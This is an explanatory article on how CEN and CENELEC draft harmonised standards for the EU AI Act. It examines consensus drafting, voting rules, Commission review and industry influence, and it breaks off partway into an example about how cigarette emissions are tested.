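# Can consensus standards bodies write meaningful requirements for how AI systems behave?

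## What is a harmonised standard, and when is a requirement in it meaningful?

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a private standards organisation writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. The law states in general terms what a product must achieve. The standard specifies what to measure, what to record and what to do before the product goes on sale. Makers of toys, machinery and medical devices have worked this way for decades.

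The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this arrangement to AI. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Among other things, providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, must make them robust and make it possible for people to oversee them. The Act doesn't specify how robust a system has to be or how to show that the oversight works. The Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in these details. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries, and they work by consensus. It is not obvious that this process can produce requirements that change how AI systems behave, and judging whether it can requires some legal background.

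### How EU product law divides the work

In the early 1980s European legislators were still writing technical detail into the law itself, often with a separate directive for each product. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) was meant to end this practice. Under the New Approach, legislators set only essential requirements, the binding results that a product must achieve, and standards organisations write the technical specifications. These specifications are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product which conforms to a harmonised standard meets the essential requirements. A producer who does not follow the standard must prove that the product meets them.

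The Council wanted legislators to word the essential requirements precisely enough that certification bodies could certify products against them immediately, even without a standard. It also let member states take a dangerous product off the market despite its paperwork, and one of the grounds was "a shortcoming in the standards themselves". A member state could also challenge a standard directly, and the Commission could then withdraw it from the official list. This power to challenge a standard survives as the formal objection, which the European Parliament can now use as well.

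In 2008 EU legislators extended the New Approach into a common system of product law, the New Legislative Framework. It consists of Regulation 765/2008, Decision 768/2008 and the later Regulation 2019/1020, according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. These acts kept the split between essential requirements and standards, and dealt with matters such as who may test and certify products, what the CE mark means, and how authorities inspect goods already on sale. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note by the accountancy body ICAEW on the Commission's handbook to these rules, lists gas appliances, recreational craft, radio equipment, pressure equipment, toys and drones among the products covered.

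A company that wants to sell a toaster in the EU is legally required to make it safe. A standards organisation has written a standard for toasters, and the European Commission has cited it by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume a toaster that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company checks and documents that the toaster complies, a process called conformity assessment. It can do this alone for a toaster, but for some riskier goods the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products before sale. The company then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toaster. The mark is the manufacturer's own claim that the product meets EU law, and no authority awards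 it.

Public authorities can rebut the presumption, but the burden is on them to prove that the product does not conform, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards. The presumption also applies only to what the standard covers. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, warns in its notice *Presumption of conformity* that even a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect, and advises users to check all the available information on how complete the standard is.

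### What the AI Act asks of a high-risk system

The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is that the system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs third-party assessment. The second is that the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first, and CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples of the second.

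The requirements themselves are short. In the amended text that a law firm reproduces in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they come to this:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and tests the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.
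- Article 10, data: the training, validation and test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider looks for harmful biases in them.
- Article 11, documentation: the provider draws up technical documents that demonstrate compliance, and keeps them up to date.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system can log events automatically over its lifetime.
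- Article 13, transparency: deployers, the organisations that use the system, get instructions on its purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks.
- Article 14, human oversight: the people assigned to the system can understand its limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system achieves an "appropriate level" of all three and performs consistently throughout its life.
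- Article 17, quality management: the provider runs a quality management system, in proportion to the size of the firm.

Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The Act sets no numerical minimum for robustness or accuracy, though Article 15 requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions. The same article requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, so the legislators evidently did not think the methods were ready.

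Article 15 gives little detail by the Council's 1985 test. A certification body assessing an exam-scoring system with only Article 15 as a guide could hardly tell whether the system's accuracy was appropriate. The wording is loose because the same sentence has to cover exam scoring, surgery and credit. As a result, the AI Act depends on its standards more heavily than the New Approach was designed to. If the standard does not settle what level is enough, the provider decides.

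AI systems differ from toasters in two further ways that give standards writers more to do. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that earlier laws of this type protected health and safety, whereas the AI Act adds fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They also note that authorities enforce the older laws sector by sector, for specific classes of product, while the AI Act treats AI as one technology that cuts across sectors. This creates a demand for horizontal standards, which apply to all AI systems whatever their use.

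In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, which closely follow the articles: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting them. According to the European Parliament, one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The requirements the standards are meant to support will apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

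### Where the standard makes a legal difference

Article 40 of the Act grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). An annex to each cited standard shows which requirement of the Act each clause is meant to serve. It is harder to say what it takes to cover a requirement. Suppose that a standard on human oversight only obliges the provider to write an oversight plan. The annex could list that clause beside Article 14, but whether the clause covers Article 14 is a matter of judgement, which the Commission has to make before it cites the standard.

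Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but Article 17, which covers quality management, is in the next section of the Act. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to a presumption for the obligations in that section too. Legislators plainly expect a cited quality management standard to carry the presumption, even if the original wording is awkward.

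Under Article 43, the provider checks its own system for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, education and credit. The Act calls this internal control. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, describes it as internal checks and document reviews, verification against all the high-risk requirements, complete technical documentation and quality management over the system's life. No notified body takes part, whether or not the provider applies a harmonised standard.

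Biometric systems are the exception, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if it has applied a standard only in part, or if there are neither harmonised standards nor common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission adopts where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body for the restricted part. So for a company that sells face-recognition software, whether an outsider has to examine its quality system and technical documents before sale can depend on whether a cited standard exists.

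AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under the procedure in that product's own law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, the manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The amendment exempted machinery from the direct application of these requirements and requires the Commission to add matching ones to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a machine builder can rely on the AI Act's standards for the same presumption of conformity.

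Standards are voluntary, though the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in free access to them, as Lewis and colleagues note. Firms still follow them for practical reasons. If a firm follows the standard, an inspector has to show what is wrong. Otherwise, the firm has to make its own case that its system is "appropriately" accurate or "effectively" overseen, without knowing what the inspector will accept. For biometrics and some products, following the standard also lets the firm avoid assessment by a notified body. The Commission adds that standards bring trust and acceptance in the market, which is plausible, since a corporate customer without AI expertise can at least ask a supplier which standard it meets.

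A weak standard is therefore worse than no standard. In recruitment or credit scoring, no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale, so the text of the standard largely determines what the company checks for. If that text is easy to satisfy, the company gains the presumption of conformity with little effort, and an authority that later suspects harm bears the burden of proof. The authority can still act, but it has more work to do than if no standard existed.

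### Four kinds of clause

A standard is a long list of clauses, which can be sorted into four kinds by what they do. The toaster clauses below are invented examples.

| Kind of clause | What it fixes | Example for a toaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process requirement | What the organisation must do, plan or document | The manufacturer shall list the ways in which the toaster could start a fire, and decide what to do about each. |
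| Information to users | What the manufacturer must tell the user | The instructions shall warn against reaching into the slots with a knife. |
| Test method | How to measure a property of the product | Run the toaster at its highest setting for ten minutes, then measure the temperature at the centre of each side wall. |
| Performance limit | A measured value that the product must reach or may not exceed | The side walls shall not become hotter than 80 °C. |

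Standards for physical products tend to pair a test method with a performance limit, because a test result can't show whether a product passes unless there is a limit to compare it with. A limit is also ambiguous without a test method, since 80 °C could refer to the side wall or the rim, after one minute or after ten.

Most requirements in the AI Act's articles are of the first two kinds. Those on risk management, documentation and quality management are mostly process requirements, while Article 13 and the duty to declare accuracy concern information to users. Articles 14 and 15 concern the system itself, but they set no test method or limit.

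*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published soon after the Act was adopted, calls for requirements that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" and whose results people can verify. It rules out presumption of conformity for documents that contain only guidance. But it also accepts that a standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to list the right oversight measures for each. It instead expects general requirements, largely about process, that cover how providers choose and test their metrics, thresholds and oversight measures, and what evidence they keep.

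A requirement to document something can be meaningful even if it sets no numerical limit. We therefore can't judge a requirement by its type, or conclude that AI standards will necessarily be empty because they rely on documentation.

### Three tests for a meaningful requirement

A requirement counts as meaningful here if it passes three tests. The tests are this reference's own and have no standing in EU law.

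A requirement satisfies the agreement test if two competent assessors, working separately with the same product and documents, would reach the same verdict. If one passes the product and the other fails it, the result depends on who did the assessing. The requirement "The system shall be adequately robust" fails the test for this reason.

A requirement passes the failure test if some product on the market would not meet it. If every product already meets a clause, nobody has to change anything because of it. But a good clause in an old standard may have driven the bad products out years ago, so the test for an old clause is whether it would exclude products that manufacturers sold before it existed, or would sell without it.

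A requirement meets the harm test if passing it predicts less harm in use. Ideally, one would check this by comparing the accident records of products that pass with those of products that fail. Where no such records exist, one has to argue from how the harm happens. A hot wall burns hands, so limiting the wall's temperature should mean fewer burns. For software that ranks job applicants, the argument from a clause in a standard to a person wrongly turned away has more steps, and any of them may be missing.

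The agreement test comes before the other two. If assessors disagree about which products pass, there is no definite group of passing products, and it makes no sense to ask whether that group is safer than the rest.

A process requirement can pass all three tests. One example is a clause that requires the manufacturer to check the earth connection of every metal toaster before packing and scrap each one that fails. This clause governs what the factory does, rather than how the toaster is designed. Two assessors who visit the factory will agree on whether the check takes place, a factory that samples one toaster in a hundred will not comply, and a metal toaster with a broken earth connection can kill the person who touches it. The fire-hazard clause in the table does much worse, because any manufacturer can produce a list and assessors will differ on whether the list is good enough.

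A numerical limit can fail each of these tests separately. If the toaster's limit is set at 300 °C, no toaster on sale will fail. If the standard doesn't say where to measure the temperature, assessors will disagree. If the limit applies to the underside, which nobody touches, passing will predict very little about burns.

The same happens with AI, but it is harder to see. Imagine a standard that required CV-sorting software to be 95% accurate. If the standard did not name a data set for measuring accuracy, two assessors could test the same software on different applications and reach different verdicts. If it did name one, and the right answers in it were human recruiters' past decisions, software that copied those recruiters' prejudices would score well. The threshold would look strict, and some products would fail it, but passing would be little evidence that a product avoided the harm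 the Act was meant to prevent.

The AI Act itself contains one process rule that is fairly meaningful. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires measures to ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the rule disproportionate. An assessor can check whether the measures allow one person to act alone, and a system that allows this fails. It is less certain that the rule reduces harm. Two people who each look at the face afresh may well catch a false match, but the second review may add little if the reviewer first sees the software's answer and a colleague's approval.

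Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it does not name who sets them, which in practice leaves it to the provider. Two assessors can establish from dated records whether the threshold was set before the test, and a provider that picked it after seeing the results would fail. But a provider can also choose a threshold so low that its system is sure to pass. To prevent this, a standard would have to require the provider to justify the threshold by the harm that errors cause in the intended use, and specify what counts as a justification precisely enough for two assessors to agree on it.

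## How does a draft become a harmonised standard, and where can a requirement be lost?

A committee can put a strict clause into its first draft and still publish a standard without it. Between the first draft and citation, the text goes through a working group, a technical committee, up to two national votes and a review by the Commission. At each stage someone can soften the wording, or keep the wording and remove its legal effect.

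### The request

The procedure begins with a standardisation request from the Commission, which names the legal provisions that need support and sets deadlines. The Commission can't cite a standard without such a request (CEN and CENELEC, *From policy to practice*, 2026), so a standard that a committee writes on its own initiative never gives the presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC can refuse the Commission's request. Each has a Technical Board, with one delegate from every national member, that decides by weighted vote whether to accept. In a webinar for their committees, CEN and CENELEC (2021) said that after a refusal they usually invite the Commission to renegotiate, but that it is not obliged to.

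The wording of the request affects every later stage, because the Commission judges the finished drafts against both the request and the law. If a request includes specifications on human oversight but does not mention test methods, the committee can leave test methods out and still deliver what the Commission ordered. A topic can also fail for lack of interest, since a project needs at least five national members who commit to take part.

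### Drafting by consensus

A working group writes the text. Under CEN and CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), its members are experts, mostly appointed by national standards bodies, who serve in a personal capacity. The rules still advise them to know their countries' positions, so that CEN and CENELEC's national members don't reject the draft later.

The working group answers to a technical committee, which for AI is JTC 21. Each country sends a single delegation to the committee, and the national body must make sure the delegation's view takes account of all affected interests at home. It usually does this through a mirror committee, a domestic group of companies, authorities and civil society organisations that follows the European committee's work.

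The experts and delegations work by consensus, which is weaker than unanimity. CEN's voting guidance, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes. Consensus is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It also requires a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's chair aims first for unanimity, then for consensus, and judges whether any opposition is sustained. If consensus is impossible, the national members can decide by majority and record the opposition.

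A minority therefore has no veto, but it can make agreeing on a clause slow and unpleasant. For example, some experts might want the side walls of a toaster to stay below 80 °C, while others represent factories whose toasters reach 95 °C. The group could pay for burn studies, outvote the objectors and risk a fight in the national votes, or write that the walls "shall not become excessively hot". Nobody would object to that wording, because every manufacturer would believe its toaster already complies.

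Dropping a numerical limit from a draft is sometimes justified. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a horizontal standard, which covers all AI systems, cannot set meaningful performance thresholds, since a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want the horizontal standard to define the tests and sector standards to add the limits. This division is sensible if someone writes the sector standards, since otherwise no standard sets the limit.

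Small edits can have large effects because drafters give certain verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters also label each part of a standard as normative or informative. A product must meet the requirements in the normative parts to conform, while the informative parts only explain or advise. The table shows how these words and labels change the effect of an invented toaster clause.

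| Edit | Text after the edit | Result for a toaster whose walls reach 90 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The side walls shall not become hotter than 80 °C. | It does not conform. |
| An adjective replaces the number | The side walls shall not exceed an appropriate temperature. | Assessors may disagree. |
| "Should" replaces "shall" | The side walls should not become hotter than 80 °C. | It conforms. |
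| The clause moves to an informative annex | Example: a manufacturer may choose a limit of 80 °C. | It conforms. |

The word "appropriate" makes the clause fail the agreement test. The last two versions don't pass the failure test, since no toaster can fail a recommendation or an example. All the versions still mention wall temperature, so a reader who skims the table of contents would think the standard deals with burns.

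Outsiders can seldom trace edits like these. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the participating bodies. The public can compare the enquiry draft with the published standard, but not with the earlier versions, over which most of the bargaining takes place.

### Two national votes

When the technical committee has reached consensus, it sends the draft out for a public enquiry, which lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a national member asks beforehand for more time. Anyone with an interest can comment, and the national members also vote. The committee must then decide how to handle each comment. The enquiry is the best chance for an outsider to have a missing number added to the text, or for a company to have one removed.

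If the enquiry vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may skip the Formal Vote and publish. Otherwise the members hold an eight-week Formal Vote on the final text. The vote cannot be extended, and each member can only approve, reject or abstain. After a positive vote the committee may correct obvious editorial errors. It can change the technical content only in exceptional cases, with the Technical Board's approval, to prevent a deficient standard. CEN and CENELEC have shortened this procedure for the delayed AI standards.

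The Formal Vote is too late for a member to raise a vague clause for the first time. According to CEN, a member that approved the enquiry draft should reject the final one only if the text has changed substantially or the Commission's consultant has assessed it negatively. A member that rejects it for another reason can expect the committee's secretary to call to discuss its vote. New technical comments are held until the next revision, and committees have to review a standard only once every five years.

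The thresholds differ between the two organisations:

- In CEN, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.
- In CENELEC, a simple majority must be in favour, along with at least 71% of the weighted votes, where larger countries have more weight.

JTC 21 assigns each of its projects to one of the two organisations, and that organisation's rules apply.

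CEN and CENELEC also count the votes on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for those in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). If the two counts differ, the European Economic Area count decides. The national bodies of the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia can therefore vote on a requested standard, but their votes cannot change the outcome. CEN and CENELEC introduced separate rules for requested standards to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, according to CEN's *Voting policy*.

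That leaves 29 members whose votes decide the matter in CEN. Germany and France together have a third of these countries' population, by the figures in the rules. If all 29 vote, Germany and France need only one more country of Austria's size to pass 35% and block a draft that the other 26 support. Drafters know this, so they have a reason to soften a clause that two or three large countries dislike.

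Abstentions don't count in any of these totals, and CEN tells its members to abstain if they have no national consensus or no expertise. A few countries with active mirror committees can therefore decide the vote on a specialised subject.

If the enquiry fails, the committee may hold a second one. If there is still no consensus, it must either drop the project or consider publishing the text as a lesser document, such as a technical specification. Companies can use a technical specification, but it can't become a harmonised standard, because by definition only a full European standard can.

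A successful vote can also remove existing national requirements. National members must publish the European standard unchanged, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. During the standstill, which begins when the project starts, they also may not publish new national standards that contradict the European one or add requirements within its scope. If one country's standard limited toaster walls to 70 °C and the European standard requires only an "appropriate" temperature, that country must withdraw its 70 °C limit.

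### Annex Z and the checklist

Annex Z is what standards writers call the annex that maps a standard's clauses to the law. If the annex does not link a clause to any legal requirement, the clause is still part of the standard, but meeting it gives no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC can even remove a standard's whole link to EU law and keep the standard in their catalogue. The opposite mistake is to link a clause to an article that it barely addresses. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes lawsuits more likely.

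The Commission can hire outside experts, called harmonised standards assessment (HAS) consultants, to check drafts and their mappings. The consultants work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The committee must fill in the same checklist before each vote. If it doesn't, the central office rejects the draft, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Presentation of the new EC/HAS ESOs Common checklist* (2023).

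According to CEN and CENELEC's (2023) slides on a joint action plan with the Commission, an assessment that finds "lack of compliance" is not a reason to reject a draft if the committee shows, in tracked changes or a table, how it has addressed the problems.

The European Commission described the main criteria when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked how it would review the AI standards:

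- The requirements are coherent with EU law, and the standard neither interprets the legal requirements nor repeats them unsuitably.
- The text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible, and suitable for demonstrating compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the firm that makes it or the firm's competence and resources.

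The criteria on arbitrary choices and reproducible tests amount to the agreement test. A consultant who applied them strictly would reject "appropriate temperature". But none of the four criteria requires checking whether any product would fail. A toaster standard with a limit of 300 °C and a precise measuring method would satisfy all four. The Commission also says it will assess whether the AI standards guarantee a level of protection in line with the Act's requirements. That assessment is closer to the harm test, but the Commission did not give the Ombudsman a method for carrying it out.

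The criterion about products and firms fits the AI Act badly. A standard for the quality management system in Article 17 can only set requirements for the firm, such as assigning responsibilities, keeping records and auditing itself. If the checklist were applied literally, it would exclude this standard, even though the Act calls for it. The risk management duties in Article 9 have the same problem. Since the Commission intends to use the checklist for the AI standards anyway, it presumably won't enforce this criterion where the Act regulates the firm.

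The criterion should still apply to Articles 14 and 15, on human oversight and robustness, because they concern the system itself. A committee used to writing process requirements for Articles 9 and 17 could easily do the same for Article 15 by requiring a robustness policy. Of the four criteria, only this one would count against that.

For the AI standards, the Commission has decided to use its own officials instead of consultants. In February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts against the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

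The Commission also has seven representatives registered as observers in JTC 21, who explain the law and flag problems early but don't vote or draft. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements and the committee has followed the procedure. It can therefore refuse to cite a vague clause, but in this procedure it can't write a precise replacement.

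### Texts from ISO and IEC

Many European standards begin outside Europe. Before drafting anything, a European committee must find out whether an acceptable international standard already exists or whether an international committee could write one. CEN works with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, under the Vienna Agreement of 1991. CENELEC works with IEC, ISO's counterpart for electrical technology, under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which revised a 1991 arrangement. The European members can adopt a finished text or let the international committee draft one, with European and international approvals running in parallel. They can also alter the text for Europe through changes called common modifications.

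This saves work and lets a company build one product for several markets. But an international committee has no duty to implement EU law, so its text may lack, from the start, a requirement that the law needs. For example, a firm could follow ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage AI, and still not do what Article 17 requires. The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not support Article 17, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system.

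ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standardisation, says that other countries, and therefore ISO and IEC, often fall short of the European system in building consensus and including stakeholders. Consumer groups may thus have had less influence on an imported text than on a European one. The European committees also leave the periodic review of imported standards to ISO and IEC.

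### Why it takes six years

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (June 2025), on the law that governs European standardisation, reports that a harmonised standard takes six years on average, three of them for drafting and consensus-building. The enquiry and the Formal Vote together last only 20 weeks, so shortening them would save little time.

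The evaluation attributes the delays to procedural hurdles, recurring quality problems in the drafts combined with newer legal checks, heavy workloads at the standards organisations, poor coordination, and slow adoption of digital tools. It also cites a lack of competition. The Commission can send its requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, so these three may have little incentive to work faster.

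Most of the standards now cited in the Official Journal are more than five years old. This does little harm for products such as toasters, but an AI test that old would predate most of the systems it had to assess.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that, when it relied on outside consultants, quality problems commonly surfaced only when a standard came up for citation, which led to rejection or further revision. The summary doesn't include how many drafts the consultants rejected or how many finished standards the Commission never cited.

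Industry puts more of the blame on the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), a position paper from the digital industry's trade association, traces the delays in citation to changes that followed the 2016 James Elliott Construction judgment. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor them. The Commission responded with a new template for its requests, guidance for the officials who check standards before citation, and a more formal method of publishing references. DIGITALEUROPE considers this approach too prescriptive.

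The evaluation partly agrees. It calls the new steps necessary but says they have made the process more burdensome. The two explanations can both be true, since committees submit drafts with vague clauses and stricter reviewers send them back. Looser checks would speed up citation, but partly by giving legal effect to clauses that two assessors would read differently.

### Challenging a standard after citation

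If a weak clause gets through all of this, the remaining remedy within the system is a formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction removes the presumption of conformity for only part of the standard.

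Companies, consumer groups and notified bodies can't file an objection themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and by then products built to the standard are often already on sale.

The European Commission publishes its decisions on objections on its *Notification system* web page, but the evaluation's summary does not give a total. Member states have used the objection procedure against several machinery standards. The Commission reports that the system of objections "is considered to be too long, cumbersome and inefficient".

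Even a successful objection only removes the legal effect of a bad clause. The text goes back to the committee that wrote it, and any amendment needs a new enquiry and normally a new vote under the same consensus rules. If the committee originally wrote "appropriate" because its members could not agree on a number, they have to settle that disagreement before they can replace the word.

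## Who writes the standards, and to whom do they answer?

Most of the people who write harmonised standards have other jobs, and CEN and CENELEC don't pay them for drafting. Their employers usually cover their working hours and travel, often for several years. Companies that will have to comply with a standard, and consultancies that plan to advise them, can treat this as a business expense, but a charity or trade union has to raise the money first.

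### Who pays and who votes

The EU tries to correct this imbalance with grants. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it funds four organisations to represent groups with less money to spend on standards. The amounts below are yearly averages, and cover all of an organisation's work on standards, of which AI is only a part:

- SBS (Small Business Standards), for small firms: €1.65 million
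- ANEC, for consumers: €1.37 million
- ECOS, for environmental groups: €833,000
- ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, for workers: €366,000

The grants come to about €4.2 million a year. According to the Commission, they offset most of what these organisations spend on participation, and total funding grew between 2015 and 2023. It also reports that the organisations still struggle with the cost and length of projects. These findings are compatible because a grant can cover everything an organisation does and still leave it with one expert where a large company sends four.

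The four organisations can send experts to working groups and comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies vote, under the weighted rules described earlier. A trade union's expert can therefore persuade the working group and still be outvoted by the national bodies. To prevent that, unions would need people in the mirror committees of many countries. The four organisations told the Commission that patchy national participation weakens their influence in Europe.

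They do hold some useful positions in JTC 21. SBS provides the chair of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly monitors the work. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, the network of national equality bodies; and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The Commission says far more civil society experts take part than is usual for product safety standards.

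Small firms are not satisfied either. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for European standardisation, partly to widen small firms' participation (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, welcomes the aims but calls for stronger representation of small companies.

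### Two counts of the same committee

The number of JTC 21 members who work for industry is hard to establish. The committee's online platform, which only insiders can log in to, shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying, therefore did its own research for *Bias baked in* (2025) and identified 143 members. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of these 78 came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Academics made up 16% of the members and civil society 9%.

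The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still in the majority. It added that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so CEO had missed at least 57 of them. The true share of experts working for a company or consultancy was between 39%, if none of those 57 did, and 68%, if all of them did.

A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different picture. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the results showed that "civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in September that the committee had circulated the results internally and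 that a synthesis would appear in the next edition. The November edition does not contain one.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| Method | Outsiders identified the members and their employers | Members described themselves |
| People covered | 143 of more than 200 | Not public |
| Consultants | Counted with companies | Not public, possibly "independents" |
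| Main result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or "independents" |

The two results may not conflict, because a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire could reasonably tick "independent". If we take the 24 consultants out of the corporate group in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, companies make up 38% of the members and everyone else 62%. Whether the committee has a corporate majority therefore depends on how we classify the consultants.

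How to classify consultants depends on their clients. A consultant whose largest client sells recruitment software has much the same interest as that client, while one who works for a data protection authority does not. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a rule requiring consultants to disclose whom they represent, which would help to classify them. SBS experts are also hard to classify because they represent businesses but attend with public money meant to balance the influence of larger businesses.

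Members who care about diversity may also have been more willing to answer the questionnaire, which a task group led by a trade union confederation sent out to measure diversity. Without the response rate, nobody outside the committee can judge how much this might have skewed the results.

Corporate Europe Observatory's count is the better evidence because the total number of people is known and the categories are separate. It suggests that companies and consultancies supplied roughly half the members and civil society perhaps a tenth. The Commission's "more than half" is compatible with that civil society figure because it combines civil society with three other groups.

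### Who holds the pen

A headcount gives the same weight to an expert who attends two meetings a year as to one who writes the text. The questionnaire asked members how much time they spent, according to ETUC, but the committee has kept those answers internal too.

A small number of people do much of the writing. By September 2025 the draft on risk management had drawn more than 1,300 comments and the one on quality management more than 1,100. Few charities can afford to send an expert to every meeting where a working group goes through these comments. In October the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups for its six most delayed drafts. These groups, made up of experts who were already active, would finish the texts and then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.

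Some experts objected, and JTC 21's chair drew up a plan to take their concerns into account. Small groups are a sensible way to finish a late document, but choosing "already active" experts favours those whose employers had paid for regular attendance. We may learn more about a clause from the affiliations of the few people in its drafting group than from those of all 200 members.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that to influence international standards, a company needs technical expertise and money, but also has to learn of a proposal in time and have a national body that can argue for it. They surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about international product standards, including those of ISO and IEC, and found that European companies had more influence than American ones. They attribute this to Europe's national standards systems, which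 pass on information early and combine domestic interests into a single position, whereas the American system is fragmented among many competing organisations.

Their evidence compares companies with other companies, so it doesn't show how often industry defeats consumers. The mechanism probably applies to consumers too. A consumer group that first sees a draft at the public enquiry has missed most of the bargaining, and if it has no one in the national mirror committees, no delegation will defend its position.

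A better study would take twenty disputed clauses, trace each from the first draft to the published text, and record whose comments changed it. CEN and CENELEC must have most of the documents this would require, but they keep them confidential.

### A cigarette test that cigarettes could pass

Critics who say that an industry has captured a standards committee mean that the industry writes rules to suit itself. Attendance lists can't prove this, so the evidence has to come from a case in which someone has measured the product independently, such as tobacco.

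EU law limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. The Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 requires laboratories to measure these emissions by ISO methods. A machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute, with the ventilation holes in the filter left open so that air enters and dilutes the smoke.

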